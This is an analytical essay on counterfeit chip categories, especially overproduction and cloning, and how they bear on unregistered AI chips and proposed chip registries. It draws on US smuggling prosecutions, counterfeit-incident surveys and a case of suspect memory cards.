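# Overproduced and Cloned Chips as the Counterfeits Closest to Unregistered AI Chips

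## The seven types of counterfeit chip and what makes an AI chip unregistered

A counterfeit chip is an integrated circuit that someone passes off as something it is not, such as a used chip sold as new or a copy sold as genuine. The electronics trade treats counterfeits mainly as a danger to safety and revenue, since a worn-out chip may fail in an aircraft and a brand owner loses a sale. AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, raise a further concern. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and several researchers have proposed that governments keep a chip registry, a record of each AI chip's identity, its holder and sometimes its location. An unregistered AI chip is a working AI chip that a registry or an agreement between states should cover but does not list.

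A chip can go untracked in two ways. Someone may count it at the factory and then lose track of it, as happens when a smuggler diverts a shipment, or nobody outside the factory may ever count it. Engineers who study counterfeits have names for chips that a factory makes without the designer's knowledge. An overproduced chip comes from a contracted factory that makes more than its contract allows, and a cloned die is an unauthorized copy of another company's design. These seem closest to an unregistered AI chip, but whether they are depends on how a chip is made and who keeps count during production.

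### From design files to a registry entry

A designer such as Nvidia starts by producing layout files, usually in a format called GDSII, from which a foundry makes the chip. A foundry is a company, such as TSMC, that makes chips to other companies' designs. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor note in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* that companies often spread the design work over several sites and even several countries. Nobody can count copies of a file the way they count physical objects, and a thief who has the files can take them to a factory the designer doesn't know about.

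The foundry prints many copies of the chip on each wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. Each copy is a die. A physical count first becomes possible here, of wafers started and wafers finished. Then comes die test, in which a machine touches electrical probes to each die and notes the failures. The share of dies that pass is the yield, and it ties the wafer count to the chip count:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

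The designer can work out the dies per wafer from its own layout and can read the number of wafers off an invoice. For the yield it leans on the foundry. If the foundry understates the yield, it is left with good dies that appear in nobody else's books, and Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor name this as the way an untrusted foundry could make extra chips to sell. (It could also run extra wafers and keep quiet about them, in which case the yield figure might be perfectly honest.)

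The tested wafers go to a packager, which US rules call an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company). The packager saws the wafers into dies, mounts them in packages and tests the result. It can hide its yield just as a foundry can. In most AI chips, the package also holds high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that sit beside the logic die. This allows a check that isn't possible with simpler chips, because each package of a given model uses a fixed number of stacks. A secret run of AI chips therefore implies memory that someone bought and did not account for.

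Final test produces a count of working packages. By then a chip can also have a permanent unique number, which its maker can write into it after fabrication, for example by blowing tiny electrical fuses. A server maker then installs several chips in one machine. From that point the paperwork records the number of boards, servers and shipments, which a buyer or customs officer can compare with an invoice.

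A registry's rules determine when a chip is first recorded. If chips are recorded only once they are in a finished server, the registry misses every chip diverted earlier. Recording them at die test would catch far more, but only if someone checks the foundry's own figures.

### The seven types

*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2014), by Guin, Huang and colleagues, sorts counterfeits into seven types, though its abstract lists only six and leaves out tampering. The last column of the table is based on Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor's account of the supply chain.

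| Type | What it is | Example | Where it can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip sold as new | A dealer pulls chips off scrapped circuit boards, cleans them and sells them as unused | Disposal of old equipment |
| Remarked | A chip with false markings | A seller sands off a commercial-grade label and prints a military-grade one | Packager, or any later stage |
| Overproduced | A chip from outside the contract with the designer | A foundry makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the surplus | Foundry or packager |
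| Out-of-specification | A chip that failed its tests or falls short of its specification | A thief takes rejected chips from a factory and sells them as good | Foundry or packager, or any later stage |
| Cloned | A copy of a design without permission | A rival takes a chip apart, works out the circuit and has its own version made | Design stage or foundry |
| Falsely documented | A chip with forged or borrowed papers | A broker attaches one batch's test certificate to another batch | Distribution |
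| Tampered | A chip that someone has altered to do harm | An insider adds a backdoor that leaks secrets | Any stage from design onward |

The types overlap, because a recycled chip usually needs new markings before anyone will buy it as new. Recycled and remarked chips together make up more than 80 percent of reported incidents. Both usually start as chips that the maker counted and sold normally, so a record of their production exists somewhere, even though their claimed history is false.

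The 2014 survey describes overproduction as fabricating chips outside the contract, while *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* describes it as selling them. The difference hardly matters to a brand owner, who loses no customers to an unsold chip. It matters more to an overseer of AI chips, because a foundry, or a government with influence over one, might make extra chips and use them without selling any, and those chips could train a model as well as any others.

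An overproduced chip and a cloned one may be physically identical. The difference is whether the foundry had a contract with the designer, which examining the chip can't show. If an engineer takes genuine design files from one foundry to another, the second foundry's dies are clones, even though they might match the originals feature for feature. Extra chips that the original foundry made from the same files without permission would be overproduced. A clone reverse-engineered from a finished chip is easier to tell apart, because the copyist has to redraw the circuit and is likely to leave differences.

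### The Commerce Department's definition

The seven types rest on an older definition. In June 2007 the US Naval Air Systems Command, which suspected that bad parts were reaching its weapon systems, asked the Commerce Department to study the problem. The result was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), a survey of 387 companies and organisations. Its definition turns on the "original component manufacturer", the company whose product the part claims to be. An electronic part is counterfeit if it is not genuine for any one of five reasons:

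1. It is an unauthorized copy.
2. It departs from the original manufacturer's design, model or performance standards.
3. The original manufacturer did not produce it, or "unauthorized contractors" did.
4. It is an off-specification, defective or used product of the original manufacturer that someone sells as new or working.
5. It has false markings or papers.

The first and third reasons concern permission, not the condition of the part, so a chip can be flawless and identical to the real thing under any test and still be counterfeit. The bureau deliberately drew the definition broadly to include the views of different parts of the supply chain, after talking to trade associations for chipmakers and aerospace firms, a group that campaigns against the grey market, and military depots. A repair depot mostly wants to know whether a part works, while a chipmaker also cares who had the right to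 make it.

The phrase "unauthorized contractors" most plainly describes factories with no contract at all, so it does not clearly cover overproduction. A foundry that has an order for 10,000 chips and makes 11,000 is an authorized contractor, and only the last thousand chips lack permission. Those chips can still count as counterfeit if the foundry's authorization is read as limited to the quantity ordered, or if they are treated as unauthorized copies, the definition's first reason. Guin and colleagues repeat the five-part definition and derive their seven types from it, including overproduction, so they evidently think it covers overproduced chips. That seems the better reading, though the wording does not require it.

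The definition was used for a survey and has no legal force. A footnote in the assessment describes it as specific to the study and broader than the definitions industry typically uses. The bureau's picture of the supply chain also starts with the original manufacturer and runs downstream through distributors, board assemblers and defence contractors to the military. Many AI chip designers own no factory, so their foundries and packagers come before the point where the survey starts. The industry standards of the time had a similar downstream focus. Guin and colleagues list several, including AS5553 from the standards body SAE International, and object that many of them deal with parts already in circulation, mainly recycled and remarked ones.

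### Who is deceived

The victim of ordinary counterfeiting is the buyer, the brand owner, or both. A firm that pays for a new chip and gets a recycled one loses money and perhaps some safety. When a foundry sells surplus chips without the designer's knowledge, the designer loses revenue, and the buyer may suffer too because overproduced chips often skip the usual tests. These victims want to know whether a chip is genuine, so buyers send doubtful ones to laboratories. Technicians there look under a low-power microscope for scratches and traces of an older label, or X-ray the package and compare the die with a known genuine one.

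An unregistered AI chip is used to deceive the overseer, meaning the government or treaty body that is supposed to know the chip exists. The buyer often knows about the deception. A company that cannot lawfully obtain advanced chips, or wants to hide how many it has, may get exactly the working product it paid for. It will not complain, return the chip or send it to a laboratory, so the commercial pressure that exposes ordinary counterfeits is mostly absent.

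*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate, necessarily rough, that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers divert chips that have already entered the trade, sometimes with the help of false labels on servers. The designer's sales records should therefore include most smuggled chips, but they may not include overproduced ones.

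Anyone who examines a suspect AI chip can therefore put four questions to the case:

1. Is the silicon genuine, in the sense that a factory hired by the designer made it from the designer's own files?
2. Did the factory record it?
3. Did the designer know of it?
4. Could inspection of the chip alone reveal the problem?

The second question needs care because a factory's internal logs can differ from the figures it gives outsiders. A foundry that hides its yield may know exactly how many dies it has made. An auditor with access to the test machines might then detect overproduction that the designer could not.

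When a dealer sells a chip from a scrapped server as new, the chip is genuine, the factory recorded it, and the designer knew of it, but a careful inspection has a fair chance of exposing the fraud. The first three points also hold for a new AI chip that a smuggler has diverted, but inspection is unlikely to reveal the diversion because only the chip's location has changed.

An overproduced chip, which nobody outside the factory counted, looks like any other, but an inspector may be able to identify it from records. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor describe a circuit called a physically unclonable function, which turns tiny random variations in manufacturing into a unique signature for each chip. The designer stores the signatures of its genuine chips in a secure database. If an inspector later reads a chip's signature and finds no match, the chip was probably overproduced. The method depends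 on an accurate database, and it fails if whoever makes the extra chips can also add their signatures.

### What a registry would record, and whether one exists

Most proposals for an AI chip registry resemble a land register or a system of vehicle licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that each state-of-the-art chip could have a unique digital or physical identifier. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so the registry would cover the chip's life from fabrication to data centre to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes recording each chip's serial number, ownership history, location and declared use, as well as any transfer between organisations or across borders. This registry would include all AI chips above a threshold of computing power, with audits of facilities to check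 that the entries are true.

Both schemes start the record at fabrication or "the point of manufacture". That phrase could mean the finished wafer, the die that passes its test, or the finished package, and a dishonest factory could exploit the gaps between these stages.

A registry of chips also differs from a record of what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses logs in which data-centre operators record which workloads they run and how large those are. An operator could cheat by splitting one large job into several that look small. Even a log that was accurate for every chip in a data centre would not cover chips in a building that inspectors do not know about.

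Before the 2024 US election, the research organisation Convergence Analysis evaluated a policy under which the Commerce Department would require companies to register high-end AI chips at manufacture and report their transfers. It judged that registration would be fairly easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 percent of the market, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. It judged that reporting of transfers between two foreign companies would be much harder to enforce because the US had no precedent for requiring it. However, registration is easy to enforce only if chip designers know about all the chips made in their name.

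As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Malaysia appears to have a government registry of AI chips in operation, though both are moving towards parts of one. The American and Malaysian measures do not show whether China keeps such a record.

The newest American rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, and its summary announces no registry. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects companies to obtain and keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers. However, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, notes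 that shipments to US-headquartered companies in five countries are exempt from a new licence requirement only if the exporter reports them to the government.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. Huizenga's version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a House amendment of June, would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of covered chips sent abroad, with the location and current end-user of each. The Secretary could also demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making or selling an exported chip. The amendment would not oblige the Secretary to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, or to apply its rules on tracking mechanisms to companies that fabricate chips but do not design them. The record would therefore begin with an export that somebody declares or discovers, well after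 the stage at which a foundry could hide a die. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose consent the bill needed agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

Malaysia, which hosts many foreign-owned data centres, is preparing a law of its own. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the government wants to know who operates the country's data centres, where they are and how many GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) they hold. The reporting duty will apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Ministers expect to bring the bill to Parliament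 in 2027. A total for each site is much less informative than an entry for each chip, because an operator could swap one GPU for another without changing the total.

Nvidia runs the nearest thing to a working registry. On 30 November it said it would require non-US neoclouds, firms that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software runs on the customer's servers, sends data to a service run by Nvidia, and can confirm cryptographically that chips from the two newest generations are authentic (TecnoAndroid 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and is meant to let Nvidia verify their identity and location when US officials carry out audits (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines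 attached*). However, it depends on the operator installing the software, which a buyer of secret chips has good reason not to do.

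## Smuggled AI servers with false labels and papers

US prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, and two are public in enough detail to show what the smugglers falsified at each step. One, Operation Gatekeeper, concerns GPUs that left the United States under a made-up brand name. The other concerns data-centre servers that Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company, built with Nvidia chips. In both cases, the chips seem to have been genuine Nvidia products acquired through ordinary sales.

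### Operation Gatekeeper

The U.S. Department of Justice's December 2025 statement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, describes charges against three men and one company. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs, which require a licence for export to China. They falsified the shipping papers, misstating the goods and their recipients. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers originating in China. In the wider operation, the authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

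According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, Gong's alleged partners obtained GPUs through intermediaries and straw purchasers, who secretly buy for someone else. They claimed that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries where no licence is necessary. The GPUs went to several US warehouses, where Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. The export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts.

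Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a logistics company in Hong Kong. He also allegedly agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the GPUs were going to China. The inspections make sense if the recipients knew the labels were false and wanted to check the chips underneath.

The statement does not explain how investigators found the network. Federal officers had evidently detained some of the equipment, because Yuan allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it released. Officers arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December. Both were in custody when the department announced the operation, and the claims against them were still allegations. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

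### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged scheme:

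1. Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region.
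4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, which then went to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) treats the whole sum as diverted, but the U.S. Department of Justice gives a figure for diversion only between late April and mid-May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million went to China. The total that reached China may be well below $2.5 billion. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company.

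Supermicro had a compliance team that checked whether customers still held the machines they had bought. The defendants allegedly responded by setting up thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking physical replicas, where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Supermicro carried out an audit in August 2025. Scannell reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away at entertainment paid for by Company-1, and Sun sent him photos and videos of the staged machines.

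TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China chip war* reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later warned Supermicro that Company-1 was diverting its orders to China. A second audit also involved dummy servers, and the bureau put a hold on Company-1's shipments.

Commerce officials did their own inspection in December 2025, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) calls a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the exporter claimed they would be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according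 to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

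Supermicro is not a defendant, and its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The nine reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November that it was investigating Supermicro and complained of limited cooperation, which the company disputes (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

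### How the falsifications match the counterfeit types

Most of the alleged falsifications resemble one of two types, remarking and false documentation.

| Falsified item | Case | Nearest type | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDKYAN labels on Nvidia GPUs | Gatekeeper | Remarked | The identity number inside the chip, if an officer reads it |
| Serial-number stickers on dummy servers | Supermicro | Remarked | The numbers inside the GPUs that should be in the server |
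| Export papers for "generic computer parts" | Gatekeeper | Falsely documented | The seller's invoice for Nvidia GPUs |
| False claims about the end user | Both | Falsely documented | Evidence of where the chips are now |

Gong's workers allegedly disguised some of the most valuable chips on the market as ordinary parts to deceive customs officers. Remarkers usually do the opposite, making a chip look better than it is so they can charge more for it.

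The dummy servers are harder to fit into the seven types of counterfeit chip, because a replica that does not work need not contain an AI chip at all. The remarking was on the stickers, which presumably carried the serial numbers that the inspectors expected. An inspector who checked the stickers against a list might have concluded that every server was present.

False documentation usually concerns the part itself, but a false end-user statement misstates who will hold it. The Commerce Department's survey definition covers false papers, so it might include the GPUs shipped as generic parts. It less clearly covers the Supermicro servers, since their final buyers apparently got the genuine machines they ordered. The smugglers used counterfeiters' methods, but most of what they delivered was not counterfeit in the usual sense. False claims about the end user can also be made before a chip exists,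 as when Huawei obtained dies that TSMC had made on an order from another company, Sophgo.

Neither set of charges mentions recycled chips, but recycling could still become a problem for a registry that tracks chips until they are destroyed. A data-centre owner might report old GPUs as scrapped and then sell them to a dealer to clean up and resell. The registry would close their entries while the chips still worked. The overseer would have been deceived about the scrapping, and would hardly care whether the next buyer thought the chips were new. An inspector who later found such a chip could still match it to its closed entry.

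Tampering normally harms the chip's user. The closest equivalent here is a chip that a registry lists correctly but whose user has disabled the features that let an overseer check on it, such as location verification. This tampering harms the overseer instead.

No public case of this kind appears to be known, and neither the Gatekeeper nor the Supermicro charges describe one. That is only weak evidence that such features would be safe from tampering, because the two groups of smugglers had no evident need to disable anything. Labels, papers and dummies were enough to mislead the people checking. If location checks become compulsory, smugglers will have a new reason to attack them. Some attacks will not require changes to the chip. For example, an operator could defeat Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence by stopping the software.

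### Counted at the factory, lost afterwards

In both cases, the falsification began after the chips had entered the market. Prosecutors can put a value on Company-1's purchases because Supermicro's orders and deliveries left records of them. The sellers of the Gatekeeper GPUs knew they were selling Nvidia products, whatever they believed about the customer. Neither statement includes factory production records, but neither suggests that a foundry or packager hid chips from Nvidia. A registry that started at the factory would therefore almost certainly have listed each chip.

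Such an entry would not have stopped the smuggling. After the Supermicro servers left for China, a registry would have kept listing Company-1 as the holder, possibly for months, until someone reported a transfer or checked the warehouse. An auditor who accepted photographs would have confirmed the error. But the registry would have listed the particular chips that should be in the warehouse. An inspector could choose servers from that list at random, switch them on and read the numbers inside their GPUs, a check that a dummy would fail at once.

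The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, illustrates the use of such a list. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show its Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the subsidiary's premises at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked or used, but no GPUs, according to an unnamed official cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said investigators believe much of the hardware Megaspeed bought went to China, possibly by private jet.

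An empty rack is suspicious only because somebody has a record of the GPUs that should be in it. It does not prove where they went, and the official's account is unconfirmed. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)), and the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in late November (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026)). Neither step is a court finding that the company broke the law. Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*), which will also require a list of purchases to check the inventory against.

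A registry that began at export, like the one the House amendment to the Chip Security Act would allow, would have been less useful than one that began at the factory. The Supermicro servers would probably have entered it correctly, as exports to Taiwan or Southeast Asia, but their entries would have become outdated when the servers moved on to China. The Gatekeeper GPUs might never have entered it, because their papers listed them as generic computer parts. They would then have been unregistered chips, even though their maker had counted them. A factory registry would have listed them before anyone could put a SANDKYAN label on them.

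A factory entry also helps if a chip turns up in the wrong place. An officer might open a box labelled as generic parts, find GPUs, and read the numbers inside them. If the registry holds those numbers, the officer can find the last recorded buyer, who may be a straw purchaser, and investigate from there. A chip that no one outside the factory counted would have no such record. Inspectors also wouldn't notice if it was missing from a data centre, because no entry would have led them to expect it there.

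### Smuggling as the larger problem today

Smugglers already move genuine chips in great numbers, so a policymaker might object that attention to uncounted chips is misplaced. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which supports the objection even if it is several times too high. The number of prosecutions also supports it. Constantin reports that in early October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes separate charges against four people for conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs. Three others allegedly tried to obtain chips worth millions of dollars for shipment through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*,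 a notice from a law-enforcement centre in Maryland.

Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore has also brought charges over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. If each server held eight GPUs, a common arrangement, there would be more than 7,300 chips in total.

A rough calculation shows how the court cases compare with the estimate. Assume that each chip, with its share of the server, costs $40,000:

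- Company-1's purchases of $2.5 billion correspond to about 62,500 chips.
- The California case, at $300 million, corresponds to about 7,500.
- The exports and attempted exports in Hsu's case, at $160 million, correspond to about 4,000.

Together these come to 74,000 chips, about a sixth of the estimated 450,000. The true share is probably lower, since some of Company-1's servers may not have reached China and some of Hsu's exports were only attempted. The share also depends on an assumed price, and the cases may not cover exactly the same period as the estimate. But if the estimate is roughly right, most smuggled chips were not part of these three cases.

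A government that wants to limit China's supply of AI chips now should therefore put more effort into stopping smuggling than into stopping factory overproduction. Much of that effort would go into random physical inspections and checks on end users, which need no new theory of counterfeits. But this objection is about priorities and doesn't settle which type of counterfeit most resembles a chip that appears in no record. Smuggling a chip can seriously breach export law even if the chip has had a complete registry entry since the day it was made.

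The court cases also overrepresent chips that left records, because prosecutors build cases from purchase orders, shipping papers and messages about deliveries. A chip that a factory made off the books would leave fewer records and be less likely to appear in an indictment. The absence of such chips from these cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist, though it is also no reason to think that they do.

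Evaders also have little reason to try anything harder while smuggling works. Company-1 allegedly obtained billions of dollars' worth of servers using false papers and a supply of replicas, without a foundry's help. If a registry and regular inspections made smuggling difficult, some buyers might look for chips that had never entered the registry. Their success would depend on whether a factory can make extra chips without its customer noticing.

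## How often factories are known to overproduce chips

There is little public evidence that contracted factories make and sell extra chips. A large US government survey found only a few reports of this, and in a widely publicised case from 2010, the engineer who suspected unauthorised production could not prove it. This doesn't show that overproduction is rare, because the usual ways of finding counterfeits work badly on physically genuine chips.

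### The Commerce Department's survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey covered the years 2005 to 2008. Its 387 respondents were 83 manufacturers of chips and simpler components, 98 distributors, 32 circuit board assemblers, 121 defence contractors and 53 Defense Department organisations. About 39 percent of them had come across at least one suspected or confirmed counterfeit.

| Year | Total incidents | Incidents reported by manufacturers |
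|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3,868 | 3,369 |
| 2006 | 8,139 | 7,295 |
| 2007 | 8,600 | 7,486 |
| 2008 (estimate) | 9,356 | 8,644 |

An incident is one encounter with a suspect part and can involve a single item or a thousand, so the table doesn't show how many counterfeits there were. The bureau warned that the increase might partly reflect better testing and record-keeping. Most respondents in most groups kept no database of counterfeits, so the bureau thought the true level was higher than reported.

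The bureau also asked respondents to sort their incidents into nine types. Among chips, the most common type was a used product re-marked as a higher grade, followed by fakes that did not work. Among simpler components, such as capacitors and diodes, non-working fakes were most common, followed by working copies of the original design.

The list also included overproduction, as "unauthorized overrun of OCM product" (OCM stands for original component manufacturer). According to a footnote, only a few respondents reported it, too few to show in the charts. At least a few organisations therefore believed they had met the problem, but the bureau gives no number and names no factory, part or quantity, so nobody can check whether they were right.

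Some respondents may have put overproduced chips under another heading. A distributor with a working chip of doubtful origin could have called it a working copy, or an "unauthorized working part packaged as new", which was another of the nine options. To call it an overrun, the distributor would have to know that a factory had exceeded its order, and they can't tell that from the chip itself. Employees of foundries and packagers are best placed to know, but the bureau did not survey those companies as a separate group, and the employees would have had little reason to report overproduction.

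Of the chipmakers surveyed, 41 percent said they were tightening contract manufacturers' obligations for disposing of "seconds" (substandard parts), defective parts and overruns. The question combined the three, so some of these companies may have been worried only about substandard or defective parts. Of the manufacturers that had encountered counterfeits, 12 percent knew of cases in which a contract manufacturer had sold them. This is weak evidence of overproduction, because contract manufacturers also buy chips to put into products and can resell counterfeits they bought from someone else.

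### Newer figures from ERAI

ERAI, a private organisation that collects reports of suspect parts and passes them to its members, has more recent figures. It reported 768 suspect counterfeit and nonconforming parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* gives a total of 1,055 for 2024, the highest since 2015. Akhoundov calls this a 25 percent increase, but these figures give 34 percent, so ERAI may have revised its 2023 figure. In May 2026, ERAI announced that the total had fallen in 2025.

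These numbers can't extend the Commerce Department's series because ERAI counts parts that organisations choose to report, including parts that merely fail to meet their specification. About half of the 2024 reports came from organisations outside the United States, according to Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025), whereas the bureau studied the American supply chain.

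ERAI's *2025 Annual Report* groups the reports by component type, and the largest groups are programmable logic, analog, microprocessor and memory chips. This breakdown doesn't help identify overproduction, because a suspect memory chip could be recycled, cloned or overproduced. Unusual reports can also skew the breakdown. In 2024, the largest category was "Other" because the US government had reported a batch of counterfeit fan assemblies.

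Supply Chain Connect also reports that parts still on sale through authorised distributors are not much less likely to be suspect than other parts. The Commerce Department similarly found that 57 percent of the incidents in 2008 involved parts still in production. Overproduced chips should mostly be current models, since a factory needs a working production line to make them. But a counterfeiter can also put a current model's label on an old chip, so these figures fit other explanations just as well.

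### Why inspectors miss extra chips

Guin and colleagues cite an estimate that recycled and remarked parts make up more than 80 percent of counterfeit incidents, which leaves less than 20 percent for the other five types together, including overproduction. This doesn't show that overproduction is a small part of the problem, because the estimate covers only the counterfeits that somebody noticed, and inspectors notice some types far more easily than others.

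A foundry prints a chip's circuit with a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. If it runs extra wafers with the same masks on the same machines, the extra dies have the same layout and materials as the ones the designer ordered. An inspector therefore can't tell them apart with an X-ray or a microscope, or with electrical tests if the extra dies work properly.

Tests for recycled chips detect signs of age. Guin and colleagues describe one method that trains a statistical classifier only on measurements from new chips and flags any chip that behaves differently. Another measures how long signals take to travel along paths in the circuit, because use changes those delays. An overproduced chip has never been used, so it should pass both tests.

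The Commerce Department's figures suggest that detection often depends on visible or functional faults. For 2008, respondents reported how they discovered about 6,800 incidents. They discovered about 60 percent of these through returns of parts as defective, poor performance, wrong markings or appearance, or test results. The bureau's list of discovery methods also included overruns by contract manufacturers, which ranked last, apparently with no incidents.

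Seventy-eight percent of manufacturers said they did not find counterfeits difficult to identify, and most of these explained that errors in markings, codes and labels are easy to spot. They were presumably thinking of counterfeits with such errors, but a packager that overproduces chips can label them correctly using the same machine it uses for authorized chips.

Reports of counterfeit chips could greatly understate how common overproduction is. Suppose that 1,000 batches of recycled chips and 1,000 batches of overproduced chips are on the market, and that buyers detect and report half of the recycled batches but only 1 percent of the overproduced ones. Overproduction would then account for 10 of the 510 reports, or about 2 percent, but half of the counterfeits. If overproduced chips are this hard to detect, buyers will report few of them whether overproduction is common or rare. The example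 isn't evidence that overproduction is common, because nobody knows the real detection rates.

Inspectors are more likely to detect overproduction when the factory is careless. If it skips testing, uses rejected material or fails to give the chips proper identity numbers, buyers may notice the faults. They may then report the chips as defective without asking whether the factory had permission to make them. The best evidence of overproduction is therefore likely to come from badly made products, as it did with some memory cards sold under the Kingston brand.

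### The Kingston memory cards

In December 2009, the American engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang was in China overseeing production of the chumby One, a small internet-connected device. His account, bunniestudios' *On MicroSD Problems*, begins with a sudden rise in failures on the assembly line. All the failing units contained Kingston microSD cards with the same lot code. Chumby had about a thousand of these cards, worth $4 to $5 each, and Kingston at first refused to take them back because they had already been programmed.

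Huang first examined the outside of the cards. Normal cards had a laser-marked lot code that changed with every tray of 96. The suspect cards all had the same code, printed with the logo's stencil. The "D" in their microSD logo also had a break in it, which Huang had seen on SanDisk's cards but hardly ever on Kingston cards sold in American shops.

He then read the identity data stored in the cards' electronics:

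- The date field was blank, which made the date come out as the year 2000, before cards of that capacity existed.
- The serial number of one suspect card was 2,400, and the others were in the hundreds or low thousands. A normal card's was 2,623,720,166.
- The codes for the manufacturer and brand looked as if somebody had confused numbers with the characters they stand for.

Huang considered very low serial numbers a typical sign of a "ghost shift", in which a worker enters the factory late at night and runs the machines off the books. According to him, ghost shifts often use marginal material that the factory meant to destroy. The products can look authentic because they come from the same production line as genuine ones.

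When Huang confronted Kingston with the evidence, the company insisted that the cards were authentic. It agreed to exchange them but never explained the strange identity data.

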